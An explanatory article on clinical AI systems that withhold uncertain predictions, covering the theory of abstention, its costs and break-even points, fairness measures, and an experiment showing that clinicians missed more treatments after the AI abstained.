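# Withholding uncertain AI predictions from clinicians: what it costs and whether it makes care fairer

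## What does it mean for a clinical AI to withhold a prediction?

Hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate, for example, the chance that a patient has sepsis or that a mammogram shows cancer. Most of these models give a prediction for every patient, but some withhold it when a case is too uncertain, and the clinician decides without one. This is called abstention. The usual argument for it is safety. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), and withholding a prediction prevents it from misleading them. However, the clinician also gets no help on the uncertain cases where the model would have been right.

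### One rule and three patients

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment matters a great deal. *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms* (Campagner, Agnello and colleagues, 2025) describes several models trained to detect sepsis from routine blood tests, using the records of 1,809 emergency patients in Palermo. Each model estimates the probability of sepsis as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then added a rule that the system reports sepsis at 0.75 or above, no sepsis below 0.25, and nothing in between.

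Suppose three patients have estimated sepsis risks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The system diagnoses sepsis in the first and no sepsis in the third, because a 0.1 chance of sepsis is a 0.9 chance of its absence. For the second, it tells the clinician only that it abstained. Only 4.6% of the Palermo patients had sepsis, so a risk of 0.5, if it is accurate, is about eleven times the average risk, but under this rule the clinician doesn't see that number.

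The confidence score here is the probability the model gives its favoured answer, which is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three patients. In selective prediction, the system shows a prediction only if the score reaches a threshold, here 0.75. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, describe this with two functions, a model *f* that makes the prediction and a selection function *g* that scores the case. The system outputs *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*) ≥ *h*, where *h* is the threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a prediction, and the abstention rate is the share that do not.

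Accuracy on shown cases is then the share of correct predictions among the cases that pass. Any other measure can also be calculated on the shown cases alone, and this can change the result quite a lot. The best sepsis model had a coverage of 97% on the Palermo patients held back for testing. Its sensitivity (the share of septic patients it detects) was 86% over all the test patients and 90% over the shown cases. Its positive predictive value (the share of its sepsis diagnoses that are right) rose from 60% to 72%.

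Those gains come from leaving missed patients out of the calculation. The test set held only about 21 patients with sepsis, and catching 18 of them gives a sensitivity of 86%. If the system abstains on one of the three it would have missed, sensitivity becomes 18 of 20, or 90%. The model has not caught anyone new, and it cannot, because abstaining only removes predictions. The effect is larger for a human-readable rule that Campagner and colleagues derived from one of their models, using two blood measurements. Its sensitivity was 81% over all patients and 94% over the cases shown. It classified one septic patient as not having sepsis and abstained on about three others (14%), and the whole improvement comes from leaving those three out.

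### Why accuracy usually rises as coverage falls

If a model's confidence tracks correctness even roughly, its least confident predictions are wrong more often than the rest, so withholding them raises the accuracy of those that remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) reports a large gain on images of the digestive tract, in a test made harder by a shift in image resolution. Accuracy was 68% when the system kept every prediction and 85% when it kept only the most confident quarter.

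The rise came mostly from normal images. Specificity, the share of normal images that the model correctly calls normal, rose from 85% to 99%. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that it correctly calls abnormal, rose from 46% to 61%, so the model still missed nearly four in ten abnormal images among its most confident predictions. Most of the remaining abnormal images were among the three quarters of cases that it passed to experts, and a single accuracy figure for the shown cases would not reveal this or the missed images.

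Withholding predictions also does not always improve every measure. The sensitivity of one of the sepsis models, a support vector machine, fell from 86% to 81% when it abstained. This happens when the withheld cases include septic patients the model would have caught. Coverage also depends on where the model runs. In the sepsis study, it stayed above 50% for every model in every cohort, which is a much weaker claim than the 97% in Palermo.

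An accuracy figure for shown cases should therefore be reported with its coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) reports that reducing coverage by 1.8 percentage points lowered the error rate on shown cases by 1.16 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the withheld cases. Very little is lost if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, but rather more is lost if the patient has to come back for another scan.

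### How a prediction comes to be withheld

AI predictions are most often withheld because the model's confidence is low, and this already happens at scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women in the German breast-screening programme whose mammograms were read by at least one radiologist with AI support. The software tagged 59% of the examinations as normal. For another 1.5%, it showed a warning only if the radiologist found nothing suspicious. The remaining 39%, roughly 102,000 women, got no classification. The design follows *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022), which simulated sending low-confidence cases to the radiologist without any indication of the AI's assessment. A radiologist can still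 infer from the missing tag that the software had low confidence that the image was normal.

A system can also abstain when several models give different predictions for the same patient. Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease dataset, trained a model on each, and compared the predictions for two patients. The average risks were similar, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across models was 7.6 points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second, so the second is the one to flag for more information. This spread is separate from how close the average risk is to 0.5. If all the models predict a risk near 0.5, the estimate is stable even though the patient's outcome is uncertain. A threshold on the average would withhold that estimate, yet show an unreliable one where the predictions average 0.8 but vary widely.

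Another way to withhold predictions is to add a second model, an auditor, that judges the first. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained auditors to predict where a model working on emergency-department records would be wrong or unstable, and then suppressed, or hid, those predictions in a simulation. An auditor can catch errors that the first model makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold always lets through. But the auditor learns from errors the first model made on its own training data, and the researchers worry that the auditor may do less well on new patients.

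Sometimes a system withholds a prediction because of a problem with the input. A blurred photograph or a missing laboratory value can make any prediction meaningless, however confident it looks. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model built from the records of 515,720 patients. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" when its data are erroneous, incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. Image-reading systems similarly reject some pictures as ungradable. In these cases, the patients who go without a prediction are those with poor data, who are not necessarily those whose disease is hard to diagnose.

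### Language models that answer anyway

A language model can also withhold a prediction by declining in words to answer. Abstention is then part of the model's own behaviour, and the evidence so far is that models do it badly.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical reasoning questions. Each question appeared in four versions: as written, with an added option to abstain, with the most informative fact deleted, and with both changes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step, got 82% of the original AMBOSS questions right and never abstained when given the option. Deleting the key fact lowered its accuracy to about 65%, and it still never abstained.

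Human annotators checked a sample of 49 questions with a missing fact, using answers from Qwen, a family of open models. They thought a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Abstaining more often is not always better. One small Qwen model abstained on 66% of the AMBOSS questions with a missing fact, but also on 56% of the complete ones, so most of its abstaining had little to do with the missing information.

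There is some reason to discount these results, because the prompt came close to instructing the models not to abstain. It stated that exactly one option was correct and asked them to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". Guessing also scored well under the scoring used, since GPT-4.1 still picked the right answer about two times in three without the key fact.

Two later tests removed the right answer, so every substantive choice was wrong. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 had scored about 83% on the intact questions, but once the right answer was gone it chose "insufficient information" only 19% of the time. The older GPT-4o did so 38% of the time. GPT-5 did lower its stated confidence, from an average of 81% to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with more than 80%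 confidence on only 19% of the questions. A hospital that withheld every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or less would therefore have blocked most of the wrong answers, though presumably also many correct answers to intact questions.

How often a model abstains also depends on how the option to abstain is worded. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on published real-world clinical cases with the correct diagnosis missing from the answer options. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, but "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%, although abstaining was the safe choice under all three wordings. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, high accuracy clearly did not come with the ability to abstain, and a hospital that wants a language model to abstain probably has to build that rule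 outside the model.

### What abstention is not

Selective prediction considers only how uncertain the model is about a case, while a related method, learning to defer, trains the system to also consider how well the human would do. Suppose a model is 60% sure about each of two scans, and radiologists are nearly always right about the first kind but little better than chance on the second. A confidence threshold would treat the two scans alike, but a system that has learned to defer would hand the first to a radiologist and might well keep the second.

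A prediction set gives the clinician several candidate diagnoses instead of one. Machcha and colleagues built theirs to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. In the simpler of their two versions, they use set-aside cases with known answers to find the lowest probability an answer can have and still be included. If that cut-off were 0.2, a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for a blood clot in the lung and 0.15 for heart failure would get a set containing pneumonia and the blood clot. Longer sets indicate more uncertainty. The 90% is an average over all patients, and Kompa and colleagues point out that no method can, in general, guarantee it for each individual. The sets can therefore contain the true diagnosis less often for some group of patients even when the average holds.

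A related practice is to show the uncertain prediction with a warning. Some writers count this as abstention. Kompa and colleagues say that an abstaining system could still display its output, and that the point is to tell the clinician to take a second look. In the stricter sense of abstention, the clinician sees no prediction, which is why the loss of help becomes an issue. A system can also respond to uncertainty by gathering more evidence. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a successor to COMPOSER that uses a language model for a further diagnostic check only when the sepsis score falls between 0.5 and 0.75, which happens about ten times a day.

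### Measuring errors and fairness

Whether withholding is fair depends on a few measures. In an invented example of how they work, a model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 10% and flags those at 80%. Groups A and B have 200 patients each.

| | Risk 80%: sick | Risk 80%: well | Risk 10%: sick | Risk 10%: well | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 10 of 90 = 11% | 20 of 110 = 18% |
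| Group B | 40 | 10 | 15 | 135 | 15 of 55 = 27% | 10 of 145 = 7% |

The false negative rate is the share of sick patients the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags as sick. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is 100% minus the false negative rate.

Calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies. This model is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% are sick, as are 10% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. Yet it misses sick patients in group B more than twice as often as in group A. Equalized odds, the standard that Brown and colleagues start from, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (sensitivity) and the same false positive rate, and the model fails on both. They measure the failure by averaging the gaps between groups in these two rates, which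 here gives about 14 percentage points. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity, as *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) explains.

The conflict in the table arises because, when a disease is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally cannot be calibrated in both groups and also have equal error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit for clinical risk models, found the same conflict on synthetic data. For tasks such as predicting hospital readmission, it prioritizes the false negative rate, on the grounds that missing a patient is itself the harm.

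Suppose an auditor model now hides the predictions for ten of the fifteen missed patients in group B. Among the cases still shown, the group's false negative rate drops to 5 of 45, or 11%, the same as group A's. The rate drops because ten sick patients are no longer counted, and their care has not yet improved. A clinician working without the predictions may catch all ten or none. Any system that abstains therefore raises the questions of who loses out when it withholds a prediction and what a fairness figure means when it leaves out some of the patients.

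## When does withholding a prediction cost more than showing it?

A hospital gains from withholding a prediction if the clinician decides better without it, by enough to outweigh the delay and extra work. The standard theory of abstention combines these effects into one number, the cost of an abstention, and derives a simple rule from it. The rule is correct, but in a clinic that number depends on how well clinicians decide alone, and someone has to measure this before the rule is very useful.

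### Chow's rule

Kompa and colleagues give the standard loss function, which assigns a loss of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to a wrong one, and α, between 0 and 1, to an abstention. Suppose the model gives its most likely answer a probability of *p*, and this probability is accurate. Showing the prediction then has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, the chance that it is wrong. Abstaining has a loss of α whatever the true answer is. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than α, which means when *p* is below 1 − α. This is Chow's rule, which goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

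If α is 0.25, the system abstains whenever *p* is below 0.75. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it therefore withholds every risk estimate between 25% and 75%, the rule Campagner and colleagues applied to sepsis. Using those cut-offs in effect treats four abstentions as equal to one wrong diagnosis. The more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system should never abstain if an abstention is at least half as bad as an error.

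### What an abstention costs in a clinic

In a clinic, a withheld case goes to a clinician who can also be wrong, so α should be the unaided clinician's expected loss on that case, plus whatever the abstention adds in delay and work. A fixed α would make sense if every withheld case went instead to a laboratory test that cost the same each time and was never wrong. If unaided clinicians misdiagnose 30% of the withheld cases, α is at least 0.3, and the range of withheld predictions should be no wider than 30% to 70%.

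Later versions of the theory let the cost of abstaining vary from case to case, as in the loss described in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues replace the fixed cost with the human's error on the case plus an optional penalty, which is the loss used in learning to defer. They also let the designer cap the share of cases that go to the human, because the human's time is limited.

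When a model's prediction is withheld, clinicians must rely on their own, which can be badly wrong. In *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor*, van Opstal, Kia and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict whether patients with a first episode of psychosis would be in remission after several weeks of treatment. The model sorts its predictions into seven categories, and the researchers suggest that clinicians can ignore the three that are labelled as unsure. The confident predictions were more than 80% accurate, but in five of the six situations tested they covered only about half of the patients. For the other half, psychiatrists would have to rely on their own judgement, and the researchers say that clinicians cannot yet reliably predict the course of the illness. The model's uncertain predictions may be no better, but it would be worth comparing them with psychiatrists' judgement before telling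 anyone to ignore them.

If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, an abstention adds no reading and may save a little time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 radiologists, that seeing AI predictions slowed readers by about 4%, or roughly seven seconds a patient. An abstention does add a full reading when a confident AI result would have replaced one.

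Chow's rule also assumes that a wrong prediction leads to a wrong decision. That holds in Mozannar and colleagues' set-up, where the model makes the final decision on every case it does not defer to a clinician. Most clinical systems only advise, so the harm from showing a prediction depends on the error rate of clinicians who have seen it. That rate will be lower than the model's if they catch its mistakes, and may be higher if they reject its good advice.

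### The break-even

With both corrections, the comparison is between the same clinicians with and without the prediction. Suppose that, on the cases a system would withhold, clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, 80% after correct advice and 55% after wrong advice. These numbers are invented. Let *q* be the share of those cases on which the model is right. If the system shows its predictions, clinicians are right in

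0.80*q* + 0.55(1 − *q*) = 0.55 + 0.25*q*

of the cases. This exceeds 0.70 when *q* is greater than 0.60, so showing is better if the model is right in more than 60% of the cases that the system would otherwise withhold.

| Model right on these cases | Clinicians right if they see the prediction | Clinicians right if they don't | Effect of withholding, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 70% | 25 fewer errors |
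| 60% | 70% | 70% | None |
| 70% | 72.5% | 70% | 25 more errors |
| 80% | 75% | 70% | 50 more errors |

In general, the break-even is the harm of wrong advice divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of correct advice, here 15 / (15 + 10), or 60%. If wrong advice did no harm, the break-even would be zero and the system should always show its predictions. Delay and extra work caused by withholding lower the break-even. If they are as bad as two additional errors per 100 cases, it falls to 52%.

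The 60% also works as a confidence threshold if the model's probabilities are accurate and clinicians respond the same way to confident and unconfident predictions. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the system should withhold predicted risks between 40% and 60%. The wider band from 25% to 75% would also withhold predictions that are right 60% to 75% of the time, and clinicians in this example would do better seeing those.

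All of these percentages must be measured on the withheld cases, which may be harder than average. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the withheld cases, and the two figures for advice stay the same. The break-even then drops to 20%, and withholding is almost certainly a mistake. The break-even rises when clinicians have information that the model lacks. If talking to the patient settles most of the cases where the model is uncertain, and clinicians alone are right 78% of the time, the break-even is 92%.

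Estimates of the harm from wrong advice vary widely. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI and 50% after seeing predictions that were mostly wrong. But *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that 69 physicians who saw wrong predictions were about as accurate as physicians who saw none. If that result is taken at face value, the break-even would be close to zero. The figure for clinicians alone is also uncertain, because simulations usually assume that clinicians who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI, and Jabbour and colleagues found signs that this is false.

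### Choosing when to advise

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that follows this logic, though not in medicine. They asked 1,096 online participants to estimate the risk that a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In one group, participants first made their own estimate. The system then showed them the algorithm's estimate only if a second model predicted that it was likely to be more accurate than theirs, which happened in about 37% of cases.

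This group averaged 0.781 on a score where 1 is perfect. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own averaged 0.770, and those who never saw it averaged 0.719. When the system chose at random whether to advise, participants averaged 0.755, which was worse than always advising. Withholding advice therefore helped only when the cases were well chosen. The choice also depended on the person's own estimate, which a threshold on the model's confidence does not use.

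Participants accepted 74% of the advice from a system that chose when to advise, compared with 31% from one that always advised. Some of that difference arose because the selected advice was better, but weighing up unneeded advice may also be a burden. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) counts this burden whenever the system contradicts the person's own decision, and its algorithm holds back advice that the person would probably reject.

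Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, separated this effect from advice quality by testing a system whose personal-finance advice was always sound. For some participants, the system abstained on randomly chosen decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the remaining advice, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. The others tended to accept less. If clinicians resemble the self-described experts, withholding some predictions could make the rest more useful. The break-even leaves out this benefit because it considers each case separately. Applying the result to clinicians is a guess, since the experiment involved financial decisions and participants judged their own expertise.

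### An uncertain prediction can still settle the decision

The break-even calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. Noti and Chen's participants made better estimates overall with selective advice, but they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice and 36% with none. A hospital where missed cases are worse than false alarms might reject such a system despite its higher score.

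When one kind of error is worse than another, that changes which predictions are worth seeing. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, and who therefore does a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. A risk of 10% is odds of one to nine, so this doctor regards missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

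The same calculation works for treatment. Say that needless treatment costs 1 and a miss costs 9. For a patient with risk *p*, treating has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and not treating has an expected cost of 9*p*. The two are equal at a risk of 10%, which is the treatment threshold. Consider what a rule that shows only risks below 25% or above 75% does with two patients:

| Risk | Expected cost of treating | Expected cost of not treating | What the rule does |
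|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 3.60 | Withholds the prediction |
| 12% | 0.88 | 1.08 | Shows the prediction |

Treatment is clearly right for the first patient, and the difference between treating and not treating is fifteen times as large as for the second. Yet the rule withholds the first patient's prediction and shows the second's. The model is uncertain whether the first patient has the disease, but a 40% risk is enough for the clinician to decide to treat. If the system reports only a diagnosis, as the sepsis models did, the second patient's result is also misleading, because it is reported as "no disease" although treating is slightly better.

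How much the first patient loses depends on what the clinician would do without the prediction. If clinicians would treat eight in ten such patients and could not tell which were sick, the average cost would be 1.2, twice the cost of treating them all. If they would treat everyone anyway, withholding the prediction adds no cost.

Chow's rule can take unequal harms into account. The expected harm of the better choice, treating or not treating, is highest at the 10% treatment threshold, where it is 0.9, so the system should withhold risks around 10% rather than 50%. If withholding a prediction has an expected harm of 0.7, the system should withhold risks between about 8% and 30%. It would then show the prediction for the patient at 40% and withhold the one for the patient at 12%, the reverse of the original rule. The band widens as the expected harm of withholding falls, and below 0.6 it includes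 the patient at 40% again. But the harm can be that low only if unaided clinicians do better than treating every such patient, which means they must have information that the model lacks.

No single band suits everyone, because people weigh the harms differently. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would choose a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system using Chow's rule only has to determine which side of the cut-offs a risk falls on. With an α of 0.2, risks of 88% and 96% lead to the same output. This is convenient for the designer but works only if every patient shares the same cut-offs, whereas showing the risk itself lets people apply their own.

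### Readers who do worse with the prediction

The case so far for showing uncertain predictions depends on clinicians being able to make sensible use of a risk of 40%, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to assess past chest X-ray cases with and without AI predictions, and compared their answers with the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. Seeing them helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made assessments worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, where a confidence threshold would withhold the prediction.

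In principle, seeing a prediction should not make a reader's decisions worse on average. If the reader combined it correctly with their own information, an uninformative prediction would simply leave their opinion unchanged. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. This differs from automation bias, the over-reliance on wrong AI advice that Mozannar and colleagues give as a reason for building systems that defer. On average, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

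Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and includes it in their estimate of the risk. The AI then reports a risk of 35%, partly because of the same shadow, and the radiologist counts the shadow again. The data are consistent with this double counting. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, but combining the information correctly would have lowered their estimates.

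This is good evidence that withholding uncertain predictions can help, and the benefit doesn't depend on clinicians trusting AI too readily. It also supports letting the AI handle some cases alone. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to allocate cases, most went either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI. A hospital that withholds uncertain predictions but still has a radiologist read every case where the AI is confident is leaving out the AI-only part of that allocation.

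Training could also change this result, because far more cases would go to radiologists with AI if they correctly combined its predictions with their own information. Of the radiologists, 48% did better on average with AI. But neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit, so it would be hard for a hospital to withhold predictions only from the radiologists they harm.

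### Predictions that depend on a random seed

Some uncertain predictions depend partly on chance during training, which is a reason to withhold them even from a clinician who uses predictions well. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five medical imaging tasks: abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, OCT scans of the retina and chest X-rays. For each task and model design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. In the main experiment, 998 of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy from the best copy of the same design.

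The 50 copies still gave conflicting predictions for some images. The share of such images ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, which had only 546 training images. A hospital normally deploys one model, so for some patients the AI's diagnosis would depend on which random numbers the developer used.

Lockfisch and colleagues then combined two, five or ten models and had the system withhold its prediction unless they all agreed. Accuracy on the shown cases rose and coverage fell. Stability (how often a second set of models gave the same answer) mostly rose. For one design on abdominal CT, it rose from 95.9% with single models to 97.5% with sets of ten. On breast ultrasound, it fell for two of the four designs, in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%, although the researchers consider the figures for sets of models conservative.

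Whether unanimity is a good rule depends on how the models split. If ten models split five to five on a yes-or-no question, exactly half of them are right, which is below the 60% in the invented example, so it is better to withhold a single model's answer. If nine of the ten agree, the majority is probably right much more often than 60% of the time, and requiring unanimity withholds a useful prediction. Lockfisch and colleagues deliberately kept the rule simple and say that the best criterion will vary with the application. A hospital could also show the average of the ten predictions, which would remove much of the influence of the random numbers without withholding anything.

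They also argue that patients are morally entitled to consistent treatment, which a random seed should not decide. This argument is somewhat persuasive against deploying a single model, but weaker as a case for abstention, because the withheld case then depends on which clinician is on duty, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment differed widely in accuracy. Better models reduce the disagreement itself. When a larger version of one design raised accuracy on the retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, the share of scans on which all 50 copies agreed rose by about ten percentage points.

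Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error they all share. On the chest X-rays, the models consistently misclassified some images, so the combined system showed those wrong answers with full agreement. Abstaining on uncertain cases does not prevent the harm from these errors, which is where automation bias is likely to be most harmful, because the clinician sees a confident prediction with no warning.

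## What do clinicians do when told that the AI has withheld its prediction?

It is convenient for researchers to assume that clinicians who know the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI. Researchers can then take the clinicians' decisions from old records and simulate the rest with simple rules, as Brown and colleagues did. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes simulated human readers as still standard in its field.

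In 2025, Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption on 259 clinicians. Withholding bad predictions brought their diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the clinicians also left more patients without a treatment they needed.

### How far bad advice misleads clinicians

The experiment grew out of an earlier trial by much the same team. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) or some combination. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised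 this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of the bias: one model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. For the biased model, the map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which should have been a strong hint that something was wrong. Clinicians who saw the maps still lost 9.1 points, and the small difference from the other half could easily be due to chance. If clinicians can't spot a bad prediction even when they can see what the model relied on, hiding the prediction is an obvious next step to try.

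The damage can be much greater than 11 points. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong AI rating. Wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

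### The withholding experiment

For the 2025 experiment, the team wrote up the cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine the correct diagnoses. A model then scored every patient from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, where 50 or more meant that the disease was likely. The researchers compared these 135 predictions with the correct diagnoses and picked out 28 that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 averaged 91%.

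Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only the accurate ones. The second group saw a message in place of each bad prediction, saying that the model was deferring to them. For example, a clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low score for COPD and only the message for heart failure. Three of the six cases contained at least one bad prediction. Before they could start, clinicians in the second group had to confirm in a multiple-choice question that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

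These are the results for the 28 bad predictions:

| | Clinicians alone | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false positive rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: false negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

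The assumption looks about right on diagnostic accuracy, which was 66% for clinicians alone and 64% after an abstention. But after an abstention, clinicians missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones. The three diagnosis rows are consistent with the disease being present in about 60% of these judgements. At that rate, clinicians alone would miss 23 diagnoses and make 11 false ones per 100 judgements, while after an abstention they would miss 28 and make 8 false ones. Accuracy hides most of this change because total errors rise only from 34 to 36.

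Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures how well people distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and, separately, how readily they say yes. The first measure, d′, was about 0.9 both when clinicians worked alone and after an abstention, compared with 0.3 after bad advice. If these figures are taken at face value, abstention did not reduce the clinicians' diagnostic skill but made them more reluctant to diagnose.

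The treatment results are worse, because nothing offsets the extra missed treatment. When the system withheld its bad predictions, needless treatment returned to its original level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw those predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues report these changes as an 18% increase in missed diagnoses and a 35% increase in missed treatments, both relative. The false negative rate rose by 7 percentage points for diagnosis (39% to 46%) and by 11 for treatment (31% to 42%), and only the rise for treatment was statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical image models, omits this distinction when it cites the experiment as showing that clinicians miss more diagnoses and treatments after an abstention than with no model at all. The evidence is suggestive at best for missed diagnoses and decent for missed treatments, but even the treatment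 result comes from one experiment that made several comparisons, and no later experiment with clinicians appears to have repeated it.

### Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants

The researchers also split the treatment results by role and by whether the clinician had used a decision-support tool before. Advanced practice practitioners are nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less medical training than physicians. The subgroups were too small for formal tests, so the figures below can only suggest explanations.

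| | Accuracy: alone | Accuracy: shown | Accuracy: withheld | Missed treatments: alone | Missed treatments: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Advanced practice practitioners (66) | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |
| Had used such tools (78) | 61% | 52% | 61% | 35% | 37% |
| Had not (181) | 64% | 52% | 55% | 30% | 43% |

Bad advice lowered the practitioners' accuracy by 18 points and the physicians' by 10. The mammography experiment found a similar but larger gap between inexperienced and experienced radiologists. Withholding the bad advice restored 13 of those points for the practitioners but only 2 for the physicians. If that difference is real, withholding does little to help physicians, who make most of these decisions in many hospitals. In both groups, the share of needed treatments missed was about ten points higher after an abstention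 than when they worked without the AI, so longer training apparently did not protect against this new error.

Experience with decision-support tools may have helped clinicians when the AI withheld its prediction. Clinicians who had used such tools recovered all the accuracy they had lost, and their rate of missed treatments barely changed. They were older than the others and more often physicians, but being a physician can't explain the difference, because physicians as a whole showed the full increase in missed treatments.

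### Why an abstention might lead to missed treatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the model had detected no disease. This would explain why diagnoses fell among patients both with and without the disease. Every clinician in the group had rejected this reading in the multiple-choice question, but a clinician could answer correctly and still forget the instruction twenty minutes later, in the middle of a case.

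The misreading is also natural for anyone used to software that only flags problems. Older detection software for mammograms marks suspicious areas, so an unmarked image is one where it found nothing. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes how readers come to rely too much on such aids and miss more cancers when the aid fails. How clinicians interpret a missing prediction therefore depends on what the system normally reports. In the German breast-screening programme, a missing "normal" tag suggests higher risk, so an abstention might lead to false alarms instead.

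Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to think something is more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure may settle on pneumonia and stop looking. If so, we might expect clinicians to overdiagnose the diseases whose scores they could see. The results show no sign of this, since the false positive rate for diagnoses with accurate predictions was 12% in both groups. But this is a weak test, because 66 of the 107 accurate predictions were for patients for whom the system withheld nothing. A better test would compare abstentions shown beside a high score for another disease with abstentions shown beside low scores.

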